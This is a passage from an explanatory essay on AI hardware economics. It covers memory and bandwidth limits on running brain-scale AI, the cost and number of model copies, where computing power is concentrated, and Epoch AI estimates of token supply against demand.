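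A company can make a single AI somewhat faster by dividing the AI's memory store among more chips, but only until synchronisation delay takes up most of the time. Adding chips doesn't shorten that delay, so growth in total bandwidth is a poor guide to how fast a single AI could think.

**The cost of a copy.** A machine with 350 GB300s would cost about $335 an hour, with its price spread over five years and electricity excluded. That is more than a worker who costs $100 an hour, but identical copies can share one memory store and use the same read of it, so a machine running hundreds of copies could be cheap per copy. Moravec anticipated part of this when he predicted that large computers at the factory would train robots, whose skills would be copied to thousands of smaller machines.

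Copies that keep learning separately cost more. If learning changes connections throughout the store, each copy eventually needs its own 100 terabytes. The cost per copy then depends on memory capacity per dollar, which has grown more slowly than anything else in the per-dollar table. If each copy's changes are small enough to store separately, most of the saving from sharing one store remains.

**Number of copies**

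The world's chips could hold roughly 20,000 separate brain-scale stores. If total capacity grows fourfold a year, they will be able to hold a million in almost three years, still far fewer than the number of human workers. They could already hold 20 million stores of 100 gigabytes each.

**Who can run a human-level AI.** Governments, universities and medium-sized companies could afford a $15 million machine, but most individuals could not. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The largest AI companies' share is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If a human-level AI fits into 10 or 100 gigabytes, this concentration would not prevent individuals from running it.

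### Whether hardware or algorithms are holding AI back

Some people, including Byrnes, believe the hardware for human-level AI already exists and researchers have yet to find the right algorithms. Byrnes thinks a gaming PC would probably be enough. Others think memory will determine how widely people can use such AI, even if a few companies build it soon. The two views are compatible, and what language models did in 2026 lends some support to both.

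Existing models do valuable intellectual work with much less memory than a brain-scale store. Epoch AI's example is Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model on Epoch's index in May 2026. Its trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, or half a percent of 100 terabytes, and fit on two GB300s. Some of Apple's software engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on AI. At the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, that buys about 5 million tokens a day, or 58 a second, which is roughly as fast as one copy of a leading model writes.

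In the robot tests of November 2026, leading models did far worse with a robot body than with free-floating grippers, which also suggests that they lack something other than bandwidth. But a much larger model might have learned the missing skills, so the tests don't rule out that the models are too small.

The amount of memory companies buy is evidence that today's methods need larger models. If developers knew how to get the same ability from 10 gigabytes, they would hardly spend so much of their budgets on memory. A better algorithm could quickly change how much memory is needed. Epoch AI expects the small, cheap models of the near future to match today's best ones, because training and running models are both becoming more efficient.

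The evidence that memory limits wide use is more direct. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens the world's GB200s and GB300s could produce if they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 tokens of context per request, they could produce 20 billion tokens a second, about as much as five billion people speaking continuously. With 128,000 tokens, which an AI agent might need to work on a large program, the total falls to 500 million.

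About 14 million software engineers use AI every day. If all of them used it as heavily as staff at Meta or the Apple engineers with the largest allowances, they alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that demand is growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. It expects a shortage that would make the best models more expensive and push ordinary users toward smaller ones. It warns that these estimates are very uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models in use are.

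Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, while rents for Nvidia's chips had risen sharply. One would expect higher rents if hardware is scarce. The fall in token prices suggests that companies are getting more out of each chip, but it could also mean that many customers have already moved to smaller models.
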